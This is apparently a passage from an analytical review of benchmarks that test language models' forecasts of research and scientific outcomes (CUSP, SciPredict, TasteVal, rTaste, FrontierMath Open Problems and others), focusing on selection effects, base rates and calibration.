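| Model | Said yes to real claims | Said yes to altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18% | 22% |

Four of the six models answered yes slightly more often to the altered claims than to the real ones. One reason may be that some alterations removed detail. For example, the real question about shielding films also required them to work with USB drives and flexible diodes, and the altered one dropped that requirement. In the painkiller example, GPT-5.4 rejected the real claim partly because it was so narrow, then accepted an altered claim with fewer conditions. Both answers counted as errors, but a claim with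 more conditions usually deserves a lower probability.

Yes/no answers also don't show which claim in a pair a forecaster considers more likely. A forecaster who gave the real claim 10% and the altered one 5% would have ranked them correctly but answered no to both. Comparing the probabilities within each pair would test discrimination better.

### An artificial base rate

The 57% share of altered claims depends on which questions Grok-3 discarded, not on how often science succeeds, so calibration on these questions is hard to interpret.

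Suppose researchers could ask 10,000 questions as narrow as the one about painkillers, 2% of the results will happen in time, and a forecaster gives each result a probability of 2%. Someone later builds a benchmark from the 200 results that happened and 265 altered versions, the same proportions as in CUSP. The forecaster answers no to all 465 questions with at least 98% confidence and is correct on about 57% of them. Its ECE is therefore at least 0.41, even though the original forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

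The six models' ECE on the yes/no questions ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, lower than this ideal forecaster's. Their mean confidence was between 56% and 76%, but their accuracy was around 50%. The models were overconfident about CUSP's questions, but they might have been less overconfident about a fair sample of possible advances. On the mechanism questions, which have no altered claims, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022. The other four had ECEs of at least 0.2.

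Llama 3.3 answered yes to 92% of all the questions, and GPT-OSS-20B to 20%. GPT-5.4 answered yes to 62%, which seems far too often for claims this narrow, unless it had picked up on how the questions were made. The models were presumably trained on much of the same scientific literature, so a bias in that literature can't by itself explain why they lean in opposite directions.

### Why even good forecasts look late

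Wu and colleagues describe the models' late predicted dates as temporal conservatism. However, every event in CUSP had happened by March 2026, so the set could not include an advance that a model correctly predicted for 2028.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could be checked at the time of evaluation. The date questions do not meet this criterion. GPT-5.4's average predicted date for events after its cutoff was August 2026, five months after the last event in the set.

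Suppose, for example, that 100 advances will happen over the next five years, spread evenly. A forecaster that can't tell them apart predicts month 30, the middle of the period, for every one. Its errors average to zero over all 100 advances. But a benchmark compiled before the five years are over contains only the advances that came early.

| Benchmark compiled after | Advances included | Mean actual date | Mean error |
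|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | month 6 | 24 months late |
| 2 years | 40 | month 12 | 18 months late |
| 3 years | 60 | month 18 | 12 months late |
| 5 years | 100 | month 30 | none |

A similar calculation is possible for the six models. Suppose that advances arrive at a constant rate, that a model correctly expects them to take *m* months on average, and that the set closes *T* months after its cutoff. On the advances that make it into the set, the model's mean error will be

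$$\frac{T}{e^{T/m}-1}$$

GPT-5.4's average prediction was 12 months after its training cutoff, and the set closed 7 months after the cutoff. With these values, the formula predicts a mean error of 8.8 months. The actual mean error was 9.5 months.

| Model | Average prediction (months after cutoff) | Actual mean error (months) | Mean error if the prediction were right (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
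| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36 | 25.6 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 35.9 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 19 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

CUSP's dates can't distinguish a pessimistic model from a calibrated one. Most of the models were about as late as they would have been if their predictions had been right. Those predictions can't all have been right, because GPT-4o's and Llama 3.3's averages differ by 31 months even though the models' training cutoffs are two months apart. The match arises because CUSP's events are spread fairly evenly over time, so the average event falls near the middle of the period whatever a model predicts.

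Two other patterns give reason to doubt that the dates reflect careful judgments about each advance. First, the models gave the same few dates repeatedly. Llama 3.3 often gave mid-2025, which is near the middle of its test period and probably explains its small errors. Second, all four models with events on both sides of their cutoff scored worse on the dates of the events before it. They may have treated any question about when something will happen as a question about the future.

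One remedy would be to tell the model that the advance appeared by March 2026 and ask for the month. A calibrated forecaster would then have no reason to name a date after that, and forecasts that were still too late would be better evidence of pessimism.

### Questions about the real future

Wu and colleagues also wrote "time capsule" questions, whose answers nobody yet knew. One concerned OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, sooner than any of the models had predicted.

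This looks like pessimism, but it is only one question, and the same selection effect can recur. If someone scores the date questions in a time capsule after a few months, only the events that happened quickly will have dates to compare with the forecasts. The slower events have to count too, and one way to include them is to ask for the probability that each event happens by a fixed date.

Some of the questions do have fixed dates. The models forecast what the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge, will be in October 2026. Their answers ranged from 59% to 68% without tools, up from 56.8% in April. Another question is whether a model that does not use the transformer, the standard design for language models, will lead a certain leaderboard by December 2028. Such questions have an answer whether progress is fast or slow. Forecasts that were consistently too low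 across a long list of them would be evidence that a model is pessimistic, though mostly about AI benchmarks and less about open problems in other fields.

### People with the same evidence

The questions covered 100 AI events. To test whether they were too hard, Wu and colleagues gave people the same search results that GPT-4o had received. The researchers had tried to restrict these results to earlier material. The date score is 1 for the exact month and falls as the error grows.

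| Question | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Mechanism | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date score | 0.65 | 0.54 |

About 64% of CUSP's yes/no questions drawn from AI papers and leaderboards are altered claims, for which the correct answer is no. If the sample had a similar mix, always answering no would have scored about 64%, only about nine points below the 73%.

The participants also had an advantage over GPT-4o, whose training data end in 2023, because they answered after many of the events had happened. They skipped any events they recognised, but someone who followed AI through 2025 would still know which approaches had caught on. The search results may also have contained later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved forecasting questions and found pervasive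 leakage of later information.

A newer model might also change the comparison. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism for 82% of all CUSP's AI papers, compared with the participants' 67%. But most of those papers appeared before GPT-5.4's training cutoff, and the human study did not test it.

### Telling feasible claims from infeasible ones

Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) tested feasibility with clearer labels in *Matter-of-Fact*. They had a language model read 500 materials-science papers and write pairs of claims, one true and one false. After balancing, they had 8,400 claims, half of them true. The models being tested then had to judge each claim using only knowledge from before its source paper appeared.

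Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored highest, at 72%, with 20 worked examples in its prompt. Given the source papers for some of the claims, the same model judged all of those claims correctly. A materials scientist who checked 100 claims against their papers ended up agreeing with 99 of the labels. The false claims therefore seem much more reliably false than CUSP's altered ones.

The claims may also have been easier to judge, because Jansen and colleagues told the model to write false claims that were clearly infeasible, and a judge can reject many of those from general knowledge of physics and chemistry. Accuracy differed by only about a point between papers from before and after each model's cutoff. Jansen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not relying on memory of the papers. The small difference also suggests that the models were judging general plausibility, which is useful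 for ruling out impossible results but less useful for predicting whether anyone will achieve a possible one.

Here too, the models tend to make different kinds of errors, which overall accuracy does not show. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly identified 87% of the true claims and 56% of the false ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, with literature search, correctly identified 60% of the true claims and 82% of the false ones, and its overall accuracy was 71%. Which model is more useful depends on the share of claims that are true, which is rarely half in research.

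Jansen and colleagues consider a system that generates hypotheses of which only 1% are true. Out of 10,000 hypotheses, o4-mini, used as a filter, would pass 60 of the 100 true ones and 1,782 of the 9,900 false ones. This would cut the number of experiments by about 80% while keeping 60% of the discoveries, which could be worthwhile. But only 3.3% of the hypotheses that passed would be true, compared with 77% on the balanced benchmark. Someone who relied on the benchmark figure would expect about 1,400 of the 1,842 experiments to succeed, but only 60 would.

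*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) contains 197 claims written by materials scientists. Each claim is rated on a five-point scale, from 95% confidence that it is infeasible to 95% confidence that it is feasible. A claim counts as feasible if a skilled team with adequate resources could achieve the claimed result with current knowledge and technology, with no deadline.

A second expert rated each claim independently. The two experts' agreement was 0.56 at first and 0.74 after the authors revised the disputed claims, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's models improved from o1 to o3 to GPT-5, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

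The ratings are opinions that nobody checked with experiments. The experts also found it much easier to write a difficult infeasible claim than a difficult feasible one. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment. Most open research questions are probably also impossible to agree on without an experiment, which makes them hard to include in a benchmark that relies on expert agreement.

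### Forecasting papers and research trends

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of what researchers would write, using 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. In one task, a model received the most influential references of a future paper and had to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 graded the results from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real paper.

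The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature, scored 5.86. A randomly chosen influential reference scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10. The agent's score was a little over a quarter of the way from the score for a closely related paper to the score for the right answer. The task has the same selection effect as CUSP because it is built from papers that researchers went on to write, and it doesn't require systems to give probabilities.

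Another PreScience task, forecasting how the share of papers on each of 202 topics will change, largely avoids the selection because every topic counts whether it grew or shrank. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical methods on this task. A method based on recent citations had the highest correlation with the actual changes, 0.61, but it predicted their size much less accurately than assigning every topic the average actual change would have. Extending past trends in a straight line had a lower correlation, 0.52, but predicted size more accurately than the citation method. Like ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts about conjectures, the citation method's forecasts were useful for ranking, but their numbers were badly wrong.

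Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid overly narrow questions in *ForeSci* by asking only about developments that the earlier literature gave some reason to expect. Their 500 tasks cover four areas of AI research. In one type of task, a model is given a fixed list of research directions and chooses the one most likely to gain momentum, typically over the next three or six months.

Forecasts by GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 for agreement with what happened later, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those by the open-weight model Qwen3-235B scored 0.63. Research agents that searched the earlier papers did only modestly better, and not on every type of task. They often cited relevant evidence and then predicted the wrong development. Adding a check between the evidence and the final choice made this less common, so at least some of the errors came from how the agents used what they had read.

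## Predictions of which research idea or experiment will work

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. A reliable ranking would tell them what to try first, so they don't necessarily need to know each idea's chance of success. Most tests of models' judgment about research ideas measure only how well the models rank the ideas, usually by asking which of two worked better.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

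*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for predicting which of two research ideas will work better, built from AI conference papers. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and describes two methods that the same paper compared. The right answer is the method that won on more of that paper's benchmarks. The dataset has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 pairs, checked by annotators, for testing. At least one method in every test pair appeared after June 2024, the training cutoff of the paper's main model, GPT-4.1.

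Without special training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52% of the pairs, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as well or slightly better. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes. With a tool that searched earlier papers, this fine-tuned model reached 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45% to 54%. When they instead trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to correct answers, it scored 48%.

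The search tool helped only when it summarised full papers. On 600 of the test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42% with no search, 39% with abstracts and 53% with summaries of whole papers. Reading only abstracts made the model favour older ideas.

The researchers also compared the trained system with 25 specialists in language processing, on 45 pairs from their field. Five specialists judged each pair.

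| Judge | Correct of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%. Its lead over the majority vote is therefore suggestive, and its lead over the best specialists could easily be luck. The system's accuracy held up when Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, so it did not seem to depend on reputation.

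The last test used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them generated by an AI system. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Wen and colleagues dropped ties, which left 33 cases. In each case, the prediction system had to predict whether the new idea had done better than its baseline, the standard method it was meant to improve on. It was right in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

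The 63.6% is also hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 33 new ideas failed to beat their baselines. If 21 failed, a judge who always chose the baseline would have had the same score.

### What counts as chance

Models often prefer whichever idea comes first in the prompt. To control for this, Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25% under this rule. One that guessed once and kept to its guess would score 50%. The score is

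$$\text{score} = c \times a$$

where *c* is the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer in both orders, and *a* is its accuracy on those pairs. GPT-4.1's 52% could mean that it was always consistent and had no insight. It could also mean that it was consistent on three quarters of the pairs and right on 69% of those. Wen and colleagues describe the models without special training as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh.

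In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) drew 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks, and asked models which idea had done better on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, giving consistent answers on 89% of the pairs and correct answers on 69% of those. Two small open models scored between 20% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from two independent guesses per pair. After fine-tuning on outcomes, one of them, Qwen3-8B, reached 77.1%.

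Part of this success probably came from recognising newer methods. Among the 869 test pairs, the newer idea won 482 and the older one 185, and in the other 202 both ideas dated from the same year. Always choosing the newer idea, and guessing when the years matched, would have scored 67%, more than GPT-5. The descriptions left out the dates, but a model can often infer them from the techniques. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right on 85% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 70% of those that the older one won.

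Mule and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this preference reflects real progress, since newer methods do tend to be better. But it doesn't help a researcher choose between two new ideas, so the model's 65% score on pairs from the same year is a better indication of how useful it would be for that choice. The model's skill also transferred poorly to other fields. It scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5, on 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction.

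### Calibration on pairs of ideas

Mule and colleagues also measured the calibration of their small models, but not of GPT-5. They took each probability from the model's internal weighting of the two answers and averaged it over both orders. The last column shows the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

| Model | Brier | ECE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.283 |
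| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.168 | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for right answers after reasoning | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.269 | 0.155 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on outcomes | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.218 |

Before fine-tuning, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama 3.1 had a better Brier score than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Fine-tuning improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score by a third but made its expected calibration error (ECE) worse, so the whole gain came from telling better ideas from worse ones. Llama 3.1 improved on both measures.

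### Why a good ranking gives no chance of success

A comparison of two ideas always has one winner, so the base rate is one half in any field, however rarely researchers improve on the state of the art. Let *g* be the amount by which an idea would beat the current record, negative if it falls short. Which of ideas A and B is better depends only on the sign of *g*_A − *g*_B, but whether A sets a record depends on the sign of *g*_A. Adding the same amount to both gains can therefore change whether A sets a record, but not which idea is better.

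Suppose a model predicts that idea A will beat the record by three points and idea B by one, but A falls one point short and B falls three points short. The model would get full marks on a pairwise test because it ranked A above B, even though it wrongly predicted that both would beat the record.

The same pairwise accuracy can therefore go with very different success rates. If each idea independently has a chance *p* of beating the record, and a judge picks the right one with probability *a* when exactly one of them would, the chosen idea succeeds with probability

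$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

| Chance for each idea | Random choice | Judge with 77% accuracy | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 29% | 36% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% | 64% |

In the first row, the judge raises the chance of success by half, which is useful if experiments are expensive. But anyone who took the 77% as the chance that the chosen idea would work would overestimate that chance by a factor of ten. Even perfect calibration on pairs would not prevent this mistake, because the 77% would be the chance that the chosen idea is the better of the two.

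Ranking can still save a good deal of work. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which candidate solutions an AI research agent should run. This raised the agent's average score on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the choosing model could first run small pilot experiments. With either method, the agent took about 15 hours to match its unaided 24-hour performance.

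### Predicting the size of an improvement

Asking for the expected gain avoids the built-in base rate, because a forecaster can predict that every candidate will make things worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested this with 2,653 records of experiments that took about 172,000 hours on H100 processors. Each of the nine research environments had one starting recipe. Every experiment changed that recipe, for example by using a different optimiser to train a small language model, and the record gave the resulting gain or loss.

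Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes it had not seen, first with no records and then with earlier results from the same environment. Rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well the predicted order matches the real one.

| Environment | Rank correlation, no records | With records | Mean error, no records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.029 bits per byte | 0.020 |
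| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.020 bits per byte | 0.009 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.6 points | 0.9 |
| Teaching a model to program | 0.48 | 0.62 | 6.0 points | 4.2 |
| Making a model run faster | 0.54 | 0.88 | 13.2 tokens per second | 1.3 |

Claude Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it was given records of past experiments. Two standard statistical methods using the same records averaged 0.56 and 0.60, so both ranked changes better than Claude Opus 5 did without records. Across 13 language models in the first environment, correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them. Raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort added only 0.04. For better predictions of this kind, giving the model a log of past experiments is therefore a better first step than paying for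 a stronger model.

Records from other environments helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five training environments. Here the language model had an advantage over the statistical methods because it could account for differences between recipes. For example, one change, a variant of the Muon optimiser, had usually helped in other environments, so a method that averaged the results of similar changes predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. But the recipe in the new environment already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

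Better predictions also led to better choices of experiments. Wang and colleagues simulated eight-round research projects in which each method chose three experiments per round. Starting with records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, compared with about $127 for a typical experiment.

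These forecasts are single numbers without probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether the model is calibrated. Their average error still gives a rough idea of how far to trust a prediction. It was 0.9 points in the mathematics environment, so a predicted gain of half a point leaves a substantial chance of a loss. The gains are also measured against a starting recipe, which is usually easier to beat than the state of the art.

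### Research taste in TasteVal

Most research involves a series of experiments, each based on the results of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models plan such a series on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The tested model designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and executes the code. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

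The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the human expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

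The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, with at least two on each, so the standard on a given task is usually the best of a few attempts. The interval is so wide because the multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring the experts on the remaining seven barely changed the result.

The multiplier measures how quickly a researcher reaches a good score. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final score relative to the experts' has doubled about every 15 months.

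Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems, so the multiplier doesn't measure how well models judge which problems are worth attempting. Every task also came with a fast and reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they had a model classify contained a component new to the literature. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. Early on, the best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

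The multiplier doesn't measure calibration either. A model can use its computing time efficiently by abandoning bad ideas as soon as the results arrive, even if it expected all of them to work. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each forecast's error by the average change between successive scores in that run.

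Predicting a repeat of the last score gave an error of 0.61, and predicting a repeat of the best score so far gave 0.56. Random variation between runs would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, which puts their error near 0.41. They were clearly better than the simple rules, but their forecasts did not include probabilities.

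### Experiments in the natural sciences

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents BrainBench, an early test outside AI research. As Wen and colleagues describe it, a model saw a published abstract and a copy with altered results, and had to pick the original. They consider the task easy, since even a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored above 80%. A model may recognise the real results because they fit the rest of the abstract better, which takes less foresight than predicting them from the method alone. Each pair also contained exactly one original, so the base rate was fixed at one half. CUSP used altered results too, but showed them one at a time.

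*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict an experiment's outcome from its set-up, without seeing any results. Specialists wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. The answer was an option from a list (40% of questions), a description of the result (32%) or a number within an accepted range (28%). Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of specialists scored about 20%. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions and getting all the others wrong would give 10% to 13%, so the weakest models had little ability to predict the results.

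The models also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer and how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The specialists' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

When Sehwag and colleagues grouped the questions by how predictable the specialists had rated them, the models' accuracy was also higher on the more predictable questions. Some outcomes were easier for the models to predict, but the models' own ratings did not identify them.

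This is a worse failure than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's overconfidence about conjectures, because the order of those forecasts still seemed to give some information. If accuracy is 20% at every level of confidence, correcting the ratings cannot show which predictions to trust.

Background facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while their confidence stayed roughly the same. Most models became less accurate when they wrote their own background notes. The newest models tested were from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

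### Forecasting whether an experiment will pass

Few of these studies ask models about success in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues ask them to predict the gain over a fixed recipe, and Jaffe and Sherburn, in their prediction test, ask for a score. Wen and colleagues, in their test on unpublished ideas, ask whether an idea beats its baseline. None of these questions calls for a probability. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asks for the probability that each experiment will succeed and has a separate agent attempt every experiment, however unpromising.

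Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once alone and once as a team of agents. For each experiment, the model set a threshold in advance, such as a difference of at least five percentage points, and then stated the probability that the result would pass it. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 37% passed.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. A forecaster who always gave the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the models' forecasts were informative. The last column of the table below shows the score for always giving the pass rate of that model's own experiments, which is a stricter standard because it uses rates nobody knew beforehand.

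| Model | Experiments that passed | Brier score of its forecasts | Always giving its own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |

Five of the six did better than this standard. On average, the three GPT-6 models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave probabilities that were too low. In the tests of self-forecasts on software and terminal tasks, every model was overconfident. One difference is that the models here were forecasting another agent's results, so they did not have to judge their own ability to do the work.

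The pass rates partly reflect how strict the thresholds were, so good ideas can have a low pass rate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, which is harder than getting the average result above it. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. The three experiments with a threshold of five percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of eight failed.

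Designing an experiment gave the models no measurable advantage in predicting its result. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as accurately as the copy that had searched the literature and written the proposals. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.179.

The models also ranked their proposals by how worthwhile they were. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. Three models, including two of the six being tested, then judged the completed experiments. The first choice matched the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing the proposal the model wrote first did about as well, so the ranking may have added little.

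Kanke's test comes closest to measuring calibration about research success, but it counts an experiment as a success if it passes a threshold the model chose, even if it doesn't improve on the state of the art. Each experiment also had to run within 45 minutes on one processor, and few started a new line of research. Setting every threshold at the best published result would make this a direct test of whether models can predict how often new ideas improve on that result.

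## How well human experts judge the same questions

Language models learn which problems are hard largely from what experts have written. Expert judgments are also the natural standard for assessing a model's judgments, but mathematicians rarely quantify a problem's difficulty before someone solves it. One exception is FrontierMath: Open Problems, an Epoch AI benchmark of problems whose answers a program can check. It launched in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July.

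### What the mathematicians rated

Most of the problems come from mathematicians who met them in their own research and would like to see them solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a survey that the contributor fills in for each problem. Contributors say how many mathematicians have made a serious attempt at the problem, and the answers for the first 14 problems ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. They also estimate how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

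The second question measures tractability by the budget needed for a 50% chance of success, rather than by the chance of success on a given budget. The contributors warned that their answers were quite possibly no better than noise. They also estimated the probability that the problem was solvable as stated, which Epoch AI wanted to be at least 80%.

The survey also covers importance, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* divides into four levels. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed the submissions for importance.

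| Rating | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | It would connect to broader questions, but no large research programme is waiting for it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this quality regularly |
| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

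Epoch AI chose the lower level when more than one seemed plausible. A problem at the lowest level must also be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it.

None of these questions is about how likely an AI system is to solve the problem. The outcomes can therefore show whether the ratings help predict which problems AI will solve, but not whether the contributors were calibrated about AI's chances of solving them.

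### Ratings and outcomes

By October 2026, at least one problem at every level had a solution.

| Problem | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Large hypergraphs without a certain property | Moderately interesting | Solved by AI |
| An elliptic curve of rank at least 30 | Moderately interesting | Solved by people and AI |
| A description of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers | Solid result | Solved by AI |
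| A polynomial with the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23 | Major advance | Solved by people, with help from AI |
| Irrationality of ζ(5) and similar constants | Breakthrough | Solved by people and AI |
| Book Ramsey numbers | Moderately interesting | Unsolved in late September |

The fifth row concerns the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + ..., called ζ(5). Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* reports a proof that no fraction equals this sum. In the last row, the problem is to find a general way to build certain graphs that avoid books, where a book is a graph made of triangles that share an edge. According to Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers*, mathematicians already had the upper bound in 1978 and had shown it to be exact for an infinite family of cases. A forecaster who judged difficulty by importance would have expected this problem to be solved long before the one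 about ζ(5).

An important problem can have a short solution, but people often treat importance and difficulty as the same thing. Romik, for example, calls the benchmark's top level the "highest difficulty classification" in his comments on it.

The division of credit is also uncertain. Epoch AI first marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, because one of its solvers had said it would probably be impossible to clearly separate the human and AI reasoning. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by directing an AI system and would probably not have solved without one. It moved the elliptic curve from "AI" to the new label. A forecast of how many problems AI would solve could therefore score differently in August and October, even if no more problems had been solved in between.

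### Expert time and AI success

The hypergraph problem allows the closest comparison between an expert's ratings and a measured success rate. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, stated the conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and failed several times to prove it. He estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had seriously tried the problem and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*.

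After GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first solution, Epoch AI gave six other models four attempts each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never succeeded. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once, for a total of 5 successes in 12 attempts. Brian's estimate could have been accurate for people throughout, while AI's chance of success rose from close to zero to about 40% from one set of models to the next. An expert's difficulty rating is therefore weak evidence of how tractable a problem is for AI, unless someone keeps checking it against current systems.

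Brian had wondered whether the model's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. His judgment of the result's value was more accurate. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* notes that his plan to write up the result for publication matched the rating he had given in advance.

The M23 problem's rating is harder to reconcile with its history. The inverse Galois problem is whether every finite group of symmetries belongs to some polynomial with rational coefficients. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians found such polynomials for 25 of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic. The last, M23, "resisted every attempt for nearly four decades", according to *Every sporadic simple group is a Galois group over Q* (Jackson, 2026). Yet in the survey in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, Epoch AI's own staff estimated that an expert would need 3–12 months to solve it.

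The two figures measure different things, because four decades on the calendar may contain little full-time work. The survey puts the number of serious attempts at 5–10, or about one every four to seven years. If each had been the full-time effort the question describes, with an independent 50% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is

$$0.5^{5} \approx 3\% \quad \text{for five attempts, and} \quad 0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\% \quad \text{for ten.}$$

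Either the guess of 3–12 months was too optimistic or most of the attempts took much less work than that. A respondent who rates both attempts and expert time could use this calculation to check whether the two answers are consistent.

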